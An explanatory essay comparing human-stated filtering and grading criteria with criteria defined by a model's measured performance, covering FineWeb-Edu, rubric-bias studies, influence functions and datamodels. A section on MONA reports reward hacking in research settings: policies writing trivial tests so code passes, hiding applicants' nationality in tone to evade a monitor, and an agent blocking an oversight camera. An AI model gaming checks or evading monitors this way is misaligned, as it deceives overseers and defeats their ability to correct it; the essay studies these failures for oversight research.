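# Human-legible criteria and downstream-utility criteria in automated judgment

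## Two ways to define what a good example is

An automated judge is a program or model that scores, ranks or filters items without a person deciding each case. Developers of AI systems use automated judges to pick the text and images that a model trains on, and to grade a model's answers and the individual steps of its reasoning. There is too much material for people to do this work by hand. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) write that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, has around 250 billion pages and grows by three to five billion each month.

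A judge can use either of two kinds of criterion, and the same item can pass one and fail the other. A legible criterion is a standard stated in words, such as "blurry" or "off-topic", that a person can apply to an item to check the judge's verdict. A utility criterion scores an item by its measured or estimated effect on another model's performance.

### One photograph and one web page

A person can judge a blurry photograph at a glance. Whether it is useful for training an image model is a separate question, which Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) measured in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*. They trained diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step, on a collection of photographs. They left a tenth of the photographs sharp and blurred the rest. Then they scored each model by the distance between its images and real, sharp ones, so a lower score is better.

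Training on the sharp tenth alone gave a score of 8.79. Adding the heavily blurred photographs as if nothing were wrong with them gave 45.32, so here "blurry, throw it out" was excellent advice. With a light blur the same move gave 2.47, far better than throwing the pictures out. Even the heavily blurred ones turned out to be useful, at 6.16, when the training used them only at steps with so much added noise that blurred and sharp images look nearly alike. So the value of a blurry photograph depends on how strong the blur is and on what the training does with it, and nobody can see the training procedure by looking at the photograph. (The experiment scores whole sets of pictures together. It gives no figure for any single one.)

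A web page can also help a model without any training. Many systems search for pages that bear on a user's question and place them in the model's input. The usual human verdict on such a page is that it is on-topic or off-topic. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) contrasts this standard, "aboutness", with an equally old one, usefulness to whoever reads the page, and points out that the reader is now often a language model. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned usefulness to a model into a subtraction:

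utility of a passage = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it

For a single question, accuracy is 1 if the right answer appears in the model's response and 0 otherwise. A passage therefore has positive utility only if the model fails without it and succeeds with it. On two of three question sets, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as good evidence met this test for a given model. An on-topic passage fails the test if the model could already answer the question or cannot use the passage.

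The human-marked passages still helped a lot. On questions that people had typed into Google, the small open model Llama 3.1-8B answered 36% correctly with no passages and 70% with the human-marked ones. Mixing in the top twenty search results, many of them off-topic, lowered accuracy to 61%, so the label "off-topic" was a reasonable sign that a passage could hurt. Passages with positive utility for that model raised accuracy to 80%, but this figure overstates the benefit of the utility criterion, because the researchers found those passages by checking which ones produced the right answer. Passages picked for a different model did worse than the human-marked ones.

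### What utility depends on

Both measurements depend on a target set, which is separate from the photograph and the page. It consists of the tasks or examples on which someone measures the helped model's performance. The target set defines what utility means, so changing it can change the verdicts. Xie observes in *What is data quality?* that good data for a model of mathematics looks different from good data for a model of law.

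Xie also doubts that a single example has a quality of its own. If the best document on the web existed in a million copies, a judge that scored each document separately would fill a million-document training set with that one text. Xie therefore assigns quality to the process that generates the data, and measures it by how well a model trained on the output performs. Scoring one item by its utility then requires an assumption about what else is in the set.

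Some of the literature uses "utility" more loosely. Albalak and colleagues use "utility function" for any rule that assigns a number to a text, including one that gives 1 to texts of more than ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 to the rest. A utility criterion in the narrower sense always refers to another model's performance.

That performance can come from different stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large and general collection. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on a smaller and more selective set, to prepare the model for a task or shape its behaviour. Both stages adjust the model to lower its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the examples. The loss on a word is high when the model gave that word a low probability. Utility criteria usually measure performance by either loss or the score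 on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. An influence score, for instance, estimates how the loss on the target set would change if one training example had more or less weight.

Judges also differ in how they are built. A classifier sorts items into categories, such as "spam" and "not spam", often with a probability attached. A language-model judge receives instructions and some material and returns a verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Developers use that score to train another model, the policy, to produce higher-scoring outputs. The type of judge does not determine which kind of criterion it applies. For example, a model that grades reasoning steps may have learned from people's verdicts on whether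 each step is correct, or from rollout labels, which give the share of sampled continuations from a step that reach the right answer.

Researchers often compare two judges by how they order items, ignoring the scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. One common version, Kendall's, is the number of pairs on which the orderings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If one judge ranks three essays A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

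### Stated, checkable, faithful

People who call a criterion legible may mean any of three things. The criterion may be *stated*, meaning only that it has been put into words. It may be *checkable*, meaning that a person who has those words and the item can work out whether a verdict is right. Or it may be *faithful*, meaning that the words describe what the judge actually responds to. A legible criterion, as defined above, must be stated and checkable. Faithfulness depends on the particular judge, so no choice of criterion can guarantee it.

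A utility criterion can be easy to state in plain English, such as "Keep the page if training on it raises scores on school exams." But nobody can apply this criterion by reading the page, and to check the verdict, someone has to run the training again.

Even when every check on a list is readable, people can be unable to verify the overall verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. One answer passes the first two of four checks by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The other passes the remaining two by picking a single option and staying under a word limit. If the first pair of checks carries 70% of the weight, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and if the second pair does, the second answer wins by the same margin. The list doesn't specify the weights, so a person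 who has confirmed every tick still can't confirm which answer wins.

Judges tend to pick a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues tested four open models that lacked step-by-step reasoning or had it switched off. They gave the models the exact ticks for 1,345 such conflicts and told them to declare each one undecided, but the models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of cases. With reasoning switched on, models broke an explicit rule of this kind only twice in 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning cannot supply a rule that the list leaves out. Where the instructions left the trade-off open, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did not state the premise behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Vague terms cause a related problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses grading instructions with phrases like "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions read differently, so two careful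 people could check the same verdict and disagree.

Faithfulness can fail even when the criterion is stated and its verdicts are checkable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale in rubrics, the written lists of checks a judge uses to score an answer. "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", while every description of quality stayed the same. A judge that follows the words should give a different number but the same verdict. Because a model's scores can vary between runs, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice and used the disagreement between those runs as a baseline.

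They tested seven judges on five collections of material. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed more verdicts than repeating the judgment did, and in 30 the difference exceeded two percentage points. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave a summary the same score 97.7% of the time when the judgment was repeated, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. Anyone can still check these verdicts by comparing the summary with the description of "excellent". But the score also depends on which end of the scale means "good", and under the rubric that has no bearing on quality. The fault may lie only in the last step, in a tendency to attach high numbers to good work. The test can't settle whether it does, but anyone who uses the scores gets the wrong number in either case.

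Asking the judge to explain its choices does not fix this. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave the two answers in each pair invented dates, 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the dates. On factual questions, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates.

Those were older models, but Lukassen and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 models. They told judges to weigh factors such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, yet rewriting an answer to sound emotional still changed the verdicts. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the reversed scale, because an angry rewrite may also be less clear.

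One rough measure of the gap is how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria predict its overall verdict. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), those scores explain between 10% and 74% of the variation in verdicts, depending on the judge. Some of the remaining variation could be noise, so the unexplained share is better read as a warning sign than as a measure of hidden criteria.

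### Chosen by results, or defined by them

A developer can pick a legible criterion because it produces better models. The criterion is still a legible one, although it is easy to confuse with a utility criterion.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a written scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small model to imitate the ratings and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text. To choose a cut-off, they trained models on the pages kept at several different scores and compared the models' benchmark results. They settled on 3, which kept 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of these tokens scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33% for a model trained on the unfiltered text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

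Results determined whether this filter was used and how strict it was, but not whether a given page is educational. A page earns its third point on the scale if it is coherent and introduces ideas from the school curriculum, which a person can check by reading it.

Under the written scale, the filter makes a mistake if it rejects a clear introduction to fractions, even if training on that page would not have improved the benchmark score. Under a utility criterion, the same rejection would be correct, and so would keeping a page of gibberish that happened to raise the score. The small model does make mistakes by the written scale, because it only approximates the ratings it learned from, but a reader can use the scale to catch and contest them.

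Some criteria chosen by results are legible only in the limited sense that people can check whether a page meets them. For the wider dataset, Penedo and colleagues began with more than fifty statistics about web pages, tested sixteen rules built on them and kept the three that improved benchmark scores most. One of these rules removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Anyone can count the lines and confirm the result, though hardly anyone would propose 12% as a standard of good writing. The rule still depends only on the page itself, so it removes a page at 10% regardless of what a model might have learned from it.

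Choosing examples by their results also leaks information about the test into the training data. Xie notes that consulting evaluation scores while designing a dataset is a form of this leakage, and recommends holding out other benchmarks to check whether the gains carry over.

This leaves a developer with three options. The first is to keep criteria legible and accept any resulting loss in performance. The second is to select by utility, whether or not anyone can describe which qualities this favours. The third is to select by utility but require someone to describe those qualities in a form that people can test against the judge's verdicts.

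## The case for criteria that people can state and check

One argument for legible criteria is that a person should be able to say what a judge is supposed to do, and to catch it doing something else before its verdicts have shaped a model. Someone can accept this argument even if legible criteria somewhat reduce performance, and even if people are bad at guessing what will help a model. How far this works depends on how faithfully a program applies the stated criterion to billions of items.

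### From words to a judge

The most direct method is to write the criterion as a rule that a computer can follow. C4, one of the first large web datasets, was filtered this way. Its builders dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, and every page that contained the filler text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in program code. When Penedo and colleagues tried these rules separately, the punctuation rule improved the trained model most but removed about 30% of the tokens, so they wrote the milder 12% rule instead. Another of their rules removes any page with at least a tenth of its characters in repeated lines.

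Rules about a page's punctuation and characters are about as checkable as criteria can be, but they cover only the surface of the page. They accept well-punctuated nonsense and reject a good programming tutorial because it contains a curly bracket.

To build FineWeb-Edu, their educational dataset, Penedo and colleagues used a language model to apply a criterion that depends on meaning. The model scored pages by adding up points. A page earns the first point for including some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the second for covering such material, even if superficially or in a disorganised way. The fourth requires something like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material. The researchers asked the model to justify its total in up to 100 words before giving it, and to think of schoolchildren so that it would not favour the abstracts of technical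 papers.

The small model trained on these ratings outputs only a score, with no reasons. It calculates the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content. At the cut-off of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82% on 50,000 pages outside its training data. F1 is high here only if the small model keeps most of the pages that the large model rated 3 or higher and few of the others, so the test involved no human verdicts.

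In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), fifteen annotators applied the FineWeb-Edu scale to 511 pages, with three people scoring each page. A majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of the pages, and for 86% the highest and lowest scores were at most two points apart. That is decent agreement, although a two-point difference can easily decide whether a page is kept. The annotators were also colleagues from one laboratory who had attended a training session. They needed the session, because in a pilot without it some people partly misunderstood the task despite having written instructions.

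The researchers used the human scores to pick three language models, and trained small classifiers to copy each one's ratings. The classifiers' rankings correlated with the human ones at about 0.7. The researchers then compared the text the classifiers selected with the text selected by the hand-written rules of FineWeb2, a multilingual dataset, in 13 languages. With a loose cut-off, the classifiers kept 4.8% more tokens than the rules did, and models trained on those tokens still did 4.6% better on benchmarks. A stricter cut-off kept 15.8% fewer tokens and improved results by 7.2%.

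The three language models ranked the pages in largely the same order but gave them different scores. Google's Gemma scored higher than the other two, so a cut-off of 3 would have kept more text with Gemma as the judge. Ali and colleagues therefore kept pages that ranked above a fixed percentage of the rest. This corrects for models that score high, but it makes the selection harder to check, because a person with the scale and the page can confirm that the page deserves a 3 but not that it ranks above 70% of the web.

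### Scores from comparisons

A judge can also compare two texts at a time instead of grading each one. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo four questions about pairs of texts: which has the more polished and beautiful writing style, which contains more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which requires greater expertise to understand. People can usually check an answer to one of these questions, but few could defend giving an essay 6 out of 10 rather than 7. The model's pairwise choices also agreed more closely with the researchers' own ranking of ten texts by style, with a Kendall correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.61 when it graded the texts one by one.

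Nobody can compare every page on the web with every other, so the comparisons have to yield a score for each text. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, s:

probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(B) − s(A))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Suppose the judge prefers text B to text A with 73% confidence, C to B with 73%, and C to A with 88%. Scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C then fit all three verdicts. (So would 5, 6 and 7, because only the differences matter.)

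Real verdicts rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If the judge preferred C to A with only 73% confidence, for example, no scores would match all three verdicts. The method would then choose the scores that make the three verdicts most likely, which are about 0 for A, 0.68 for B and 1.36 for C. These scores imply 66% confidence for B over A and for C over B, and 80% for C over A.

Wettig and colleagues collected verdicts on 250,000 pairs for each quality. They presented each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour one position. They then trained a model to predict the scores, ran it over 260 billion tokens of text, and drew 30 billion of them for training. The chance of drawing a document d next was proportional to

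e^(s(d) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how much the scores matter. With the tidy scores above, a temperature of 1 gives C a 67% chance of coming first and A a 9% chance. At a temperature of 2, the chances are 51% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the rule simply takes the highest-rated documents, and at very high temperatures the choice is random.

The researchers trained a new language model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on each selection and tested it on ten tasks covering reading comprehension, common sense and knowledge. The model trained on the random selection scored 44.9 on average.

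| Quality, in Wettig and colleagues | Highest-rated documents only | Sampling at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |

Random selection needed 50% more training data to reach a score of 46.8, so asking about documents' educational value saved a good deal of training computation. Sampling documents by their educational-value ratings improved performance on all ten tasks. Taking only the highest-rated documents always made performance worse on at least one task, probably because those documents left out too many kinds of text. The models were small, and Wettig and colleagues did not know whether the gains would carry over to larger ones.

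### What people can do with the words

A person who runs a website can read the FineWeb-Edu scale and predict roughly how a page will score. If a page they expected to pass is rejected, they can point to the line of the scale that was misapplied. They can't challenge a rejection in this way if its only justification is that an earlier training run went better.

The developer can check a sample of verdicts in the same way. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three people rate each of 100 web pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a Llama model given the same instructions, which is a large gap when a single point can decide whether a page stays. But the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot when a model rewrote them, so the gap could be smaller on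 typical web pages.

Developers can also choose which verdicts to read. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) replaces one classifier with another and looks at the 20 documents that rise most in the ranking and the 20 that fall most.

Reading the selected documents can expose a bad criterion before anyone trains a language model on them. Wettig and colleagues noticed that some documents with high scores for educational value were about schools and universities but did not teach anything. They also applied their method to a collection of web pages labelled with their authors' occupations, keeping 10% of the pages overall. Selection by required expertise kept 22% of the pages associated with postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those associated with quilters. People can argue about whether that difference is acceptable without knowing anything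 about machine learning.

Reading has its limits, because it can't reveal whether a criterion is useful. Polished writing sounds like a sensible thing to select for, yet it barely beat random selection, and the researchers had to train models to find that out. (The builders of DCLM, another web dataset, tested directly whether human judgments of quality identify useful text.)

A reasonable criterion can also have side effects that are hard to guess from its wording. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English language models, hid benchmark questions in a large collection of web text and compared how different classifiers ranked them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier consistently ranked them high, while a classifier trained on more general instructions about accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness did not. So part of an educational filter's benchmark advantage may come from letting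 in copies of the tests. This check doesn't require training a language model.

The last advantage is that a written criterion stays the same when the model being trained changes. A clear introduction to fractions gets the same score whatever the size of the model that will train on it, so developers can reuse the ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu, which dates from 2024, among the training data for a new model. The same model also trained on FineMath, whose builders used a 0-to-5 scale to rate mathematics pages for clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions. Although the wording of a criterion stays fixed, the scores can shift when a different language model applies it, as they did with Gemma.

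### When the classifier follows something else

All of this assumes that the classifier applies the written criteria, and critics dispute this. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Roughly 6% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that would get them into the training set. Two similar classifiers showed larger average increases. Anyone could use the same kind of rewriting to get material past the filter.

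Some of that increase may be correct. The FineWeb-Edu scale marks pages down for disorganised or incoherent writing and requires a clear and consistent style for the fourth point. If a rewrite makes a messy page easier to follow, a careful person applying the scale might raise its score too. The experiment can't separate this effect from a general preference for text that looks like an encyclopedia. Separating them would require people to score both versions of each page.

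The 0.77-point gap between people and the language model is harder to explain away, because both had the same instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that much of the problem starts with the language model's ratings, before the small classifier learns to copy them. If the language model rates all pages too highly, a higher cut-off fixes the problem, and the 0.7 correlation in Ali and colleagues' work suggests that the ranking is reasonably sound. But a new cut-off won't help if the model mainly overrates pages with a certain look.

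Other classifiers have no written criterion to depart from. Developers often train one to tell a small collection of trusted text from ordinary web pages, and call the result a quality score. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what such a score selects. Strict filtering generally improved performance on school science questions, but with several of the trusted collections it made the model worse at predicting the trusted text itself. The explanation lies in the formula that an ideal classifier of this kind would learn:

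score = p(trusted) / (p(trusted) + p(web))

Here p(trusted) is the probability of the page among trusted texts, and p(web) is its probability among web pages. A page can therefore score well by being unlike ordinary web pages, without being especially typical of the trusted texts, so it would be natural but wrong to describe this judge as measuring how closely a page resembles good writing.

This weakens the case for quality classifiers in general more than the case for written scales. A written scale gives people a standard to check the classifier against, which is how they found the 0.77-point gap. But checking 100 pages can only estimate how often the classifier is wrong. It can't identify which of the billions of pages were misjudged, so no one will ever reconsider most of the wrongly rejected ones.

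### Supervising the process

A more general argument for legible criteria is that people can trust work they understand, even when they can't test many versions and keep the best. For example, engineers couldn't launch many James Webb Space Telescopes to find the best design, but they expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, call this supervising a system's process, where people understand and check each step. They distinguish it from supervising outcomes, where training adjusts the whole system to improve a final result.

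Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons to prefer supervising the process rather than outcomes. First, the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late or never, so people can supervise only the process. Second, even when outcomes are available, people can measure only a stand-in for what they want. A capable enough system will eventually find ways to raise the measurement without doing the work, possibly by tampering with the instruments.

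Both reasons are weaker for filtering web pages, because benchmark results arrive within days or weeks and most pages are not written to get past a filter. The second reason is much stronger when the judge scores a policy during training, because training then pushes the policy towards whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system for one metric would almost always beat a system of separately understandable parts on that metric. It had already done so in vision and language. They hoped that process-based systems could still compete, since such a system could reject changes that made its own parts harder to understand. One reader replied that whoever runs the system would be under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome anyway. Another comment suggested devoting more of people's scarce attention to describing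 the desired outcome better and less to designing complicated processes.

### Rewarding a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of this argument into a training method. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, and training makes those that lead to high reward more common. Ordinarily an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA replaces these with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

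ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, and an early action that looks harmless sets up a later payoff. MONA gives the early action no credit for that payoff, so training does not reinforce the plan unless the overseer thinks the first step is a good idea.

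The researchers tested this in three settings, and in each they gave both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated check rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem. Ordinary training produced correct, trivial tests and code that passed them, along with poor results on a separate set of good tests. MONA's policy earned less reward in training and wrote better code. (To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.)

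In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

After ordinary training, the policy encoded nationality in its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had an extremely low margin. The monitor detected almost none of this, but the decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped only the nationalities. The policy trained with MONA scored about as well as a policy can without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

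The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one block. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and scored twice, but agents trained with MONA did not.

In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a measurement. They had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten application and used the result as the approval. Training still gave the first step no credit for the policy's own later rewards, yet the policy went back to hiding nationality in the tone because the frozen model responded to it. This bears directly on utility criteria because a rollout label also scores a step by what happens when a model continues from there.

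This is good evidence for judging actions in advance, at least in small, deliberately constructed settings, but weaker evidence for criteria stated in words. The overseer's approval came from a written check in the programming and loan tasks, but it could also come from a reward model or from the preferences of people who never explain them. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and a policy still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

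MONA also reduces performance, almost by definition, because it gives up rewards that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. To illustrate the lost performance, they cite the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have marked it down, and a program trained with MONA might never have learned to play it.

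## The case for criteria defined by what helps a model

The professionals who first called AlphaGo's 37th move a blunder judged it by how good moves usually look. People who favour utility criteria think filtering data for "quality" has the same weakness. Someone who keeps only polished writing is guessing that a model will learn more from it than from clumsy writing. When Wettig and colleagues tested that guess, selecting for polished writing barely beat random selection.

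On this view, a developer can measure what a model learns from a text instead of guessing. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose that people specify what they want at the end of training and let a program work out which data will achieve it. They expect this to be especially useful for material such as sensor readings and synthetic text, where people have weak intuitions about quality.

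Judging a training example by eye can also miss a large effect on the model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) took 591 photographs that an image classifier had correctly labelled as a dog or a fish. For each of 335 of them, they could make the classifier give the wrong label by altering just one of its 1,800 training images and retraining its last layer. The alteration was too small for a person to see, so anyone judging the original and altered training images by eye would rate them the same. However, Koh and Liang searched for these alterations, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary data have such effects.

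### The selection problem

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, turn the position into an optimisation problem. A developer has a pool of candidate examples, room to train on k of them, and a target set. The best selection is

S* = the subset S of size k with the smallest L(S)

where L(S) is the average loss on the target set of a model trained on S. (Training involves some randomness, so L(S) is also an average over training runs.) The definition makes no reference to what the examples look like.

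Training a model on one subset S gives L(S) for that subset. Finding the best subset this way would require training a model on every possible subset, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 documents from 100. Engstrom and colleagues had a pool of 217 million. All practical methods therefore estimate each example's effect without trying every combination.

### The effect of one example

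The oldest estimate is the influence function, which statisticians had worked out by the early 1980s and Koh and Liang adapted to modern machine learning. It estimates how much the target loss changes when one training example gets slightly more weight.

Suppose a model has trained on n examples, z₁ to zₙ. Write θ for its parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on an example z. The average training loss is

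R(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] / n

and training finds the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible.

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead, and ends at slightly different parameters, θ_ε. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. With ∇ for the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, this means

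∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

The next step simplifies both terms. The gradient of R is zero at θ̂, and θ_ε is close to θ̂, so ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian of R, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. In the second term, replacing θ_ε with θ̂ makes a difference of only about ε², which is small enough to ignore. That leaves

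H(θ_ε − θ̂) ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂)

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of H gives the change in the parameters:

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient on the right measures how z pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in their values. The same push moves the parameters much further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat than in directions where it rises steeply, because moving in a steep direction would quickly increase the loss on the other training examples.

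Finally, take a target example t. Its loss changes by its own gradient times the movement of the parameters. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on t:

influence = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The ᵀ means to multiply the two lists of numbers on either side entry by entry and add up the products. A negative influence means that extra weight on z lowers the target loss, so z helps. For a target set of many examples, the influence is the average over them. Removing z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the predicted change in the target loss is −influence/n.

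### Three numbers

A model with a single parameter, θ, illustrates this. The training values are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a value z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average training loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. If the target is 4, the target loss is then ½(5 − 4)², or 0.5.

The slope of the loss on z is θ − z. At θ = 5, this is 3 for the value 2, 1 for the value 4 and −4 for the value 9. The slope of the target loss is 5 − 4 = 1. Every second derivative is 1, so H is 1. The influence of z is −1 × 1 × (5 − z), or z − 5.

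| Training value | Influence on target loss | Predicted change if removed | Actual change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | +1.00 | +2.625 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.625 |
| 9 | +4 | −1.33 | 0 |

Although the value 4 matches the target exactly, the value 2 helps three times as much because the mean is too high and 2 lowers it more. A filter that selected examples for their resemblance to the target would have ranked 4 first.

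The last column comes from removing each value in turn and recomputing the mean. Without the 2, for instance, the mean is 6.5 and the target loss is ½(2.5)² = 3.125, which is 2.625 more than before. The formula puts the three values in the right order but gets the sizes wrong, because removing a third of the training data is a large change. It predicts that removing the 9 will lower the loss, but the mean moves from 5 to 3, from one above the target to one below it, so the loss stays the same.

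Now suppose the developer permanently drops the 9. The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the slope of the target loss is 3 − 4 = −1 and the influence of z becomes 3 − z, which is +1 for the 2 and −1 for the 4. The 2 has become harmful, and removing it would bring the mean to 4 and the loss to 0.

So the utility of the 2 depends on the other examples in the training set. It helps by offsetting the 9, which pulls the mean too high, but it does harm if the 9 is absent. This supports Xie's doubt that a single example has a quality of its own, and it means an influence score is valid only for the training set it was computed on.

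### Influence in real models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the average loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, so Koh and Liang compared the predictions with the results of retraining. For a simple model that recognised handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, they had to add a correction to the Hessian, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about language models. Other researchers have since found cases in which influence-based selection fails.

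People can also use the scores to find problems that are otherwise hard to find. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from a training set of 20,000 patients. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children. Its learned coefficients did not show why, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But for a child the model misclassified, each of those four patients was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

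In another test, they gave a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label and simulated a person checking and correcting labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss or checking at random. Here the utility score decided only where a person should look, and the person could still judge each label by reading the email. (Roboticists have since used influence to choose demonstrations for training robots, in a method called CUPID.)

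Koh and Liang also found that helpful examples don't have to resemble the target. Some of the training images that most helped the dog-and-fish classifier identify one photograph of a fish were pictures of dogs.

### Datamodels

An influence score extrapolates from a model that has already been trained. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took a more direct approach. They trained a very large number of models on random subsets of the data, recorded how well each one did, and fitted a simple function to predict the result from the list of examples in the subset. In its linear form, this function is

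prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where x₁ is 1 if the first example is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and so on for all d examples. (The function can also include a constant.) Each weight w is the estimated effect of including one example. The function never sees the examples themselves, only which ones are present.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and fitted a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. These datamodels predicted the margin, which is the network's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks.

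This is surprisingly good for a sum of fixed weights, given how complicated training a neural network is. The predictions also had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results when the researchers removed chosen groups of images instead of random ones. They estimated that for a fifth of the test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 specific training images would make networks misclassify the test image.

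The training images with the largest weights tended to look like the test image. In this case, a person could see at least part of why an example mattered.

The fixed weights are also the method's main limitation, because they leave out the company effect in the three-number example. Training on each possible pair of values from that example gives a target loss of 0.5 for 2 and 4, 1.125 for 2 and 9, and 3.125 for 4 and 9. A linear datamodel without a constant fits all three losses exactly with weights of −0.75 for the 2, 1.25 for the 4 and 1.875 for the 9.

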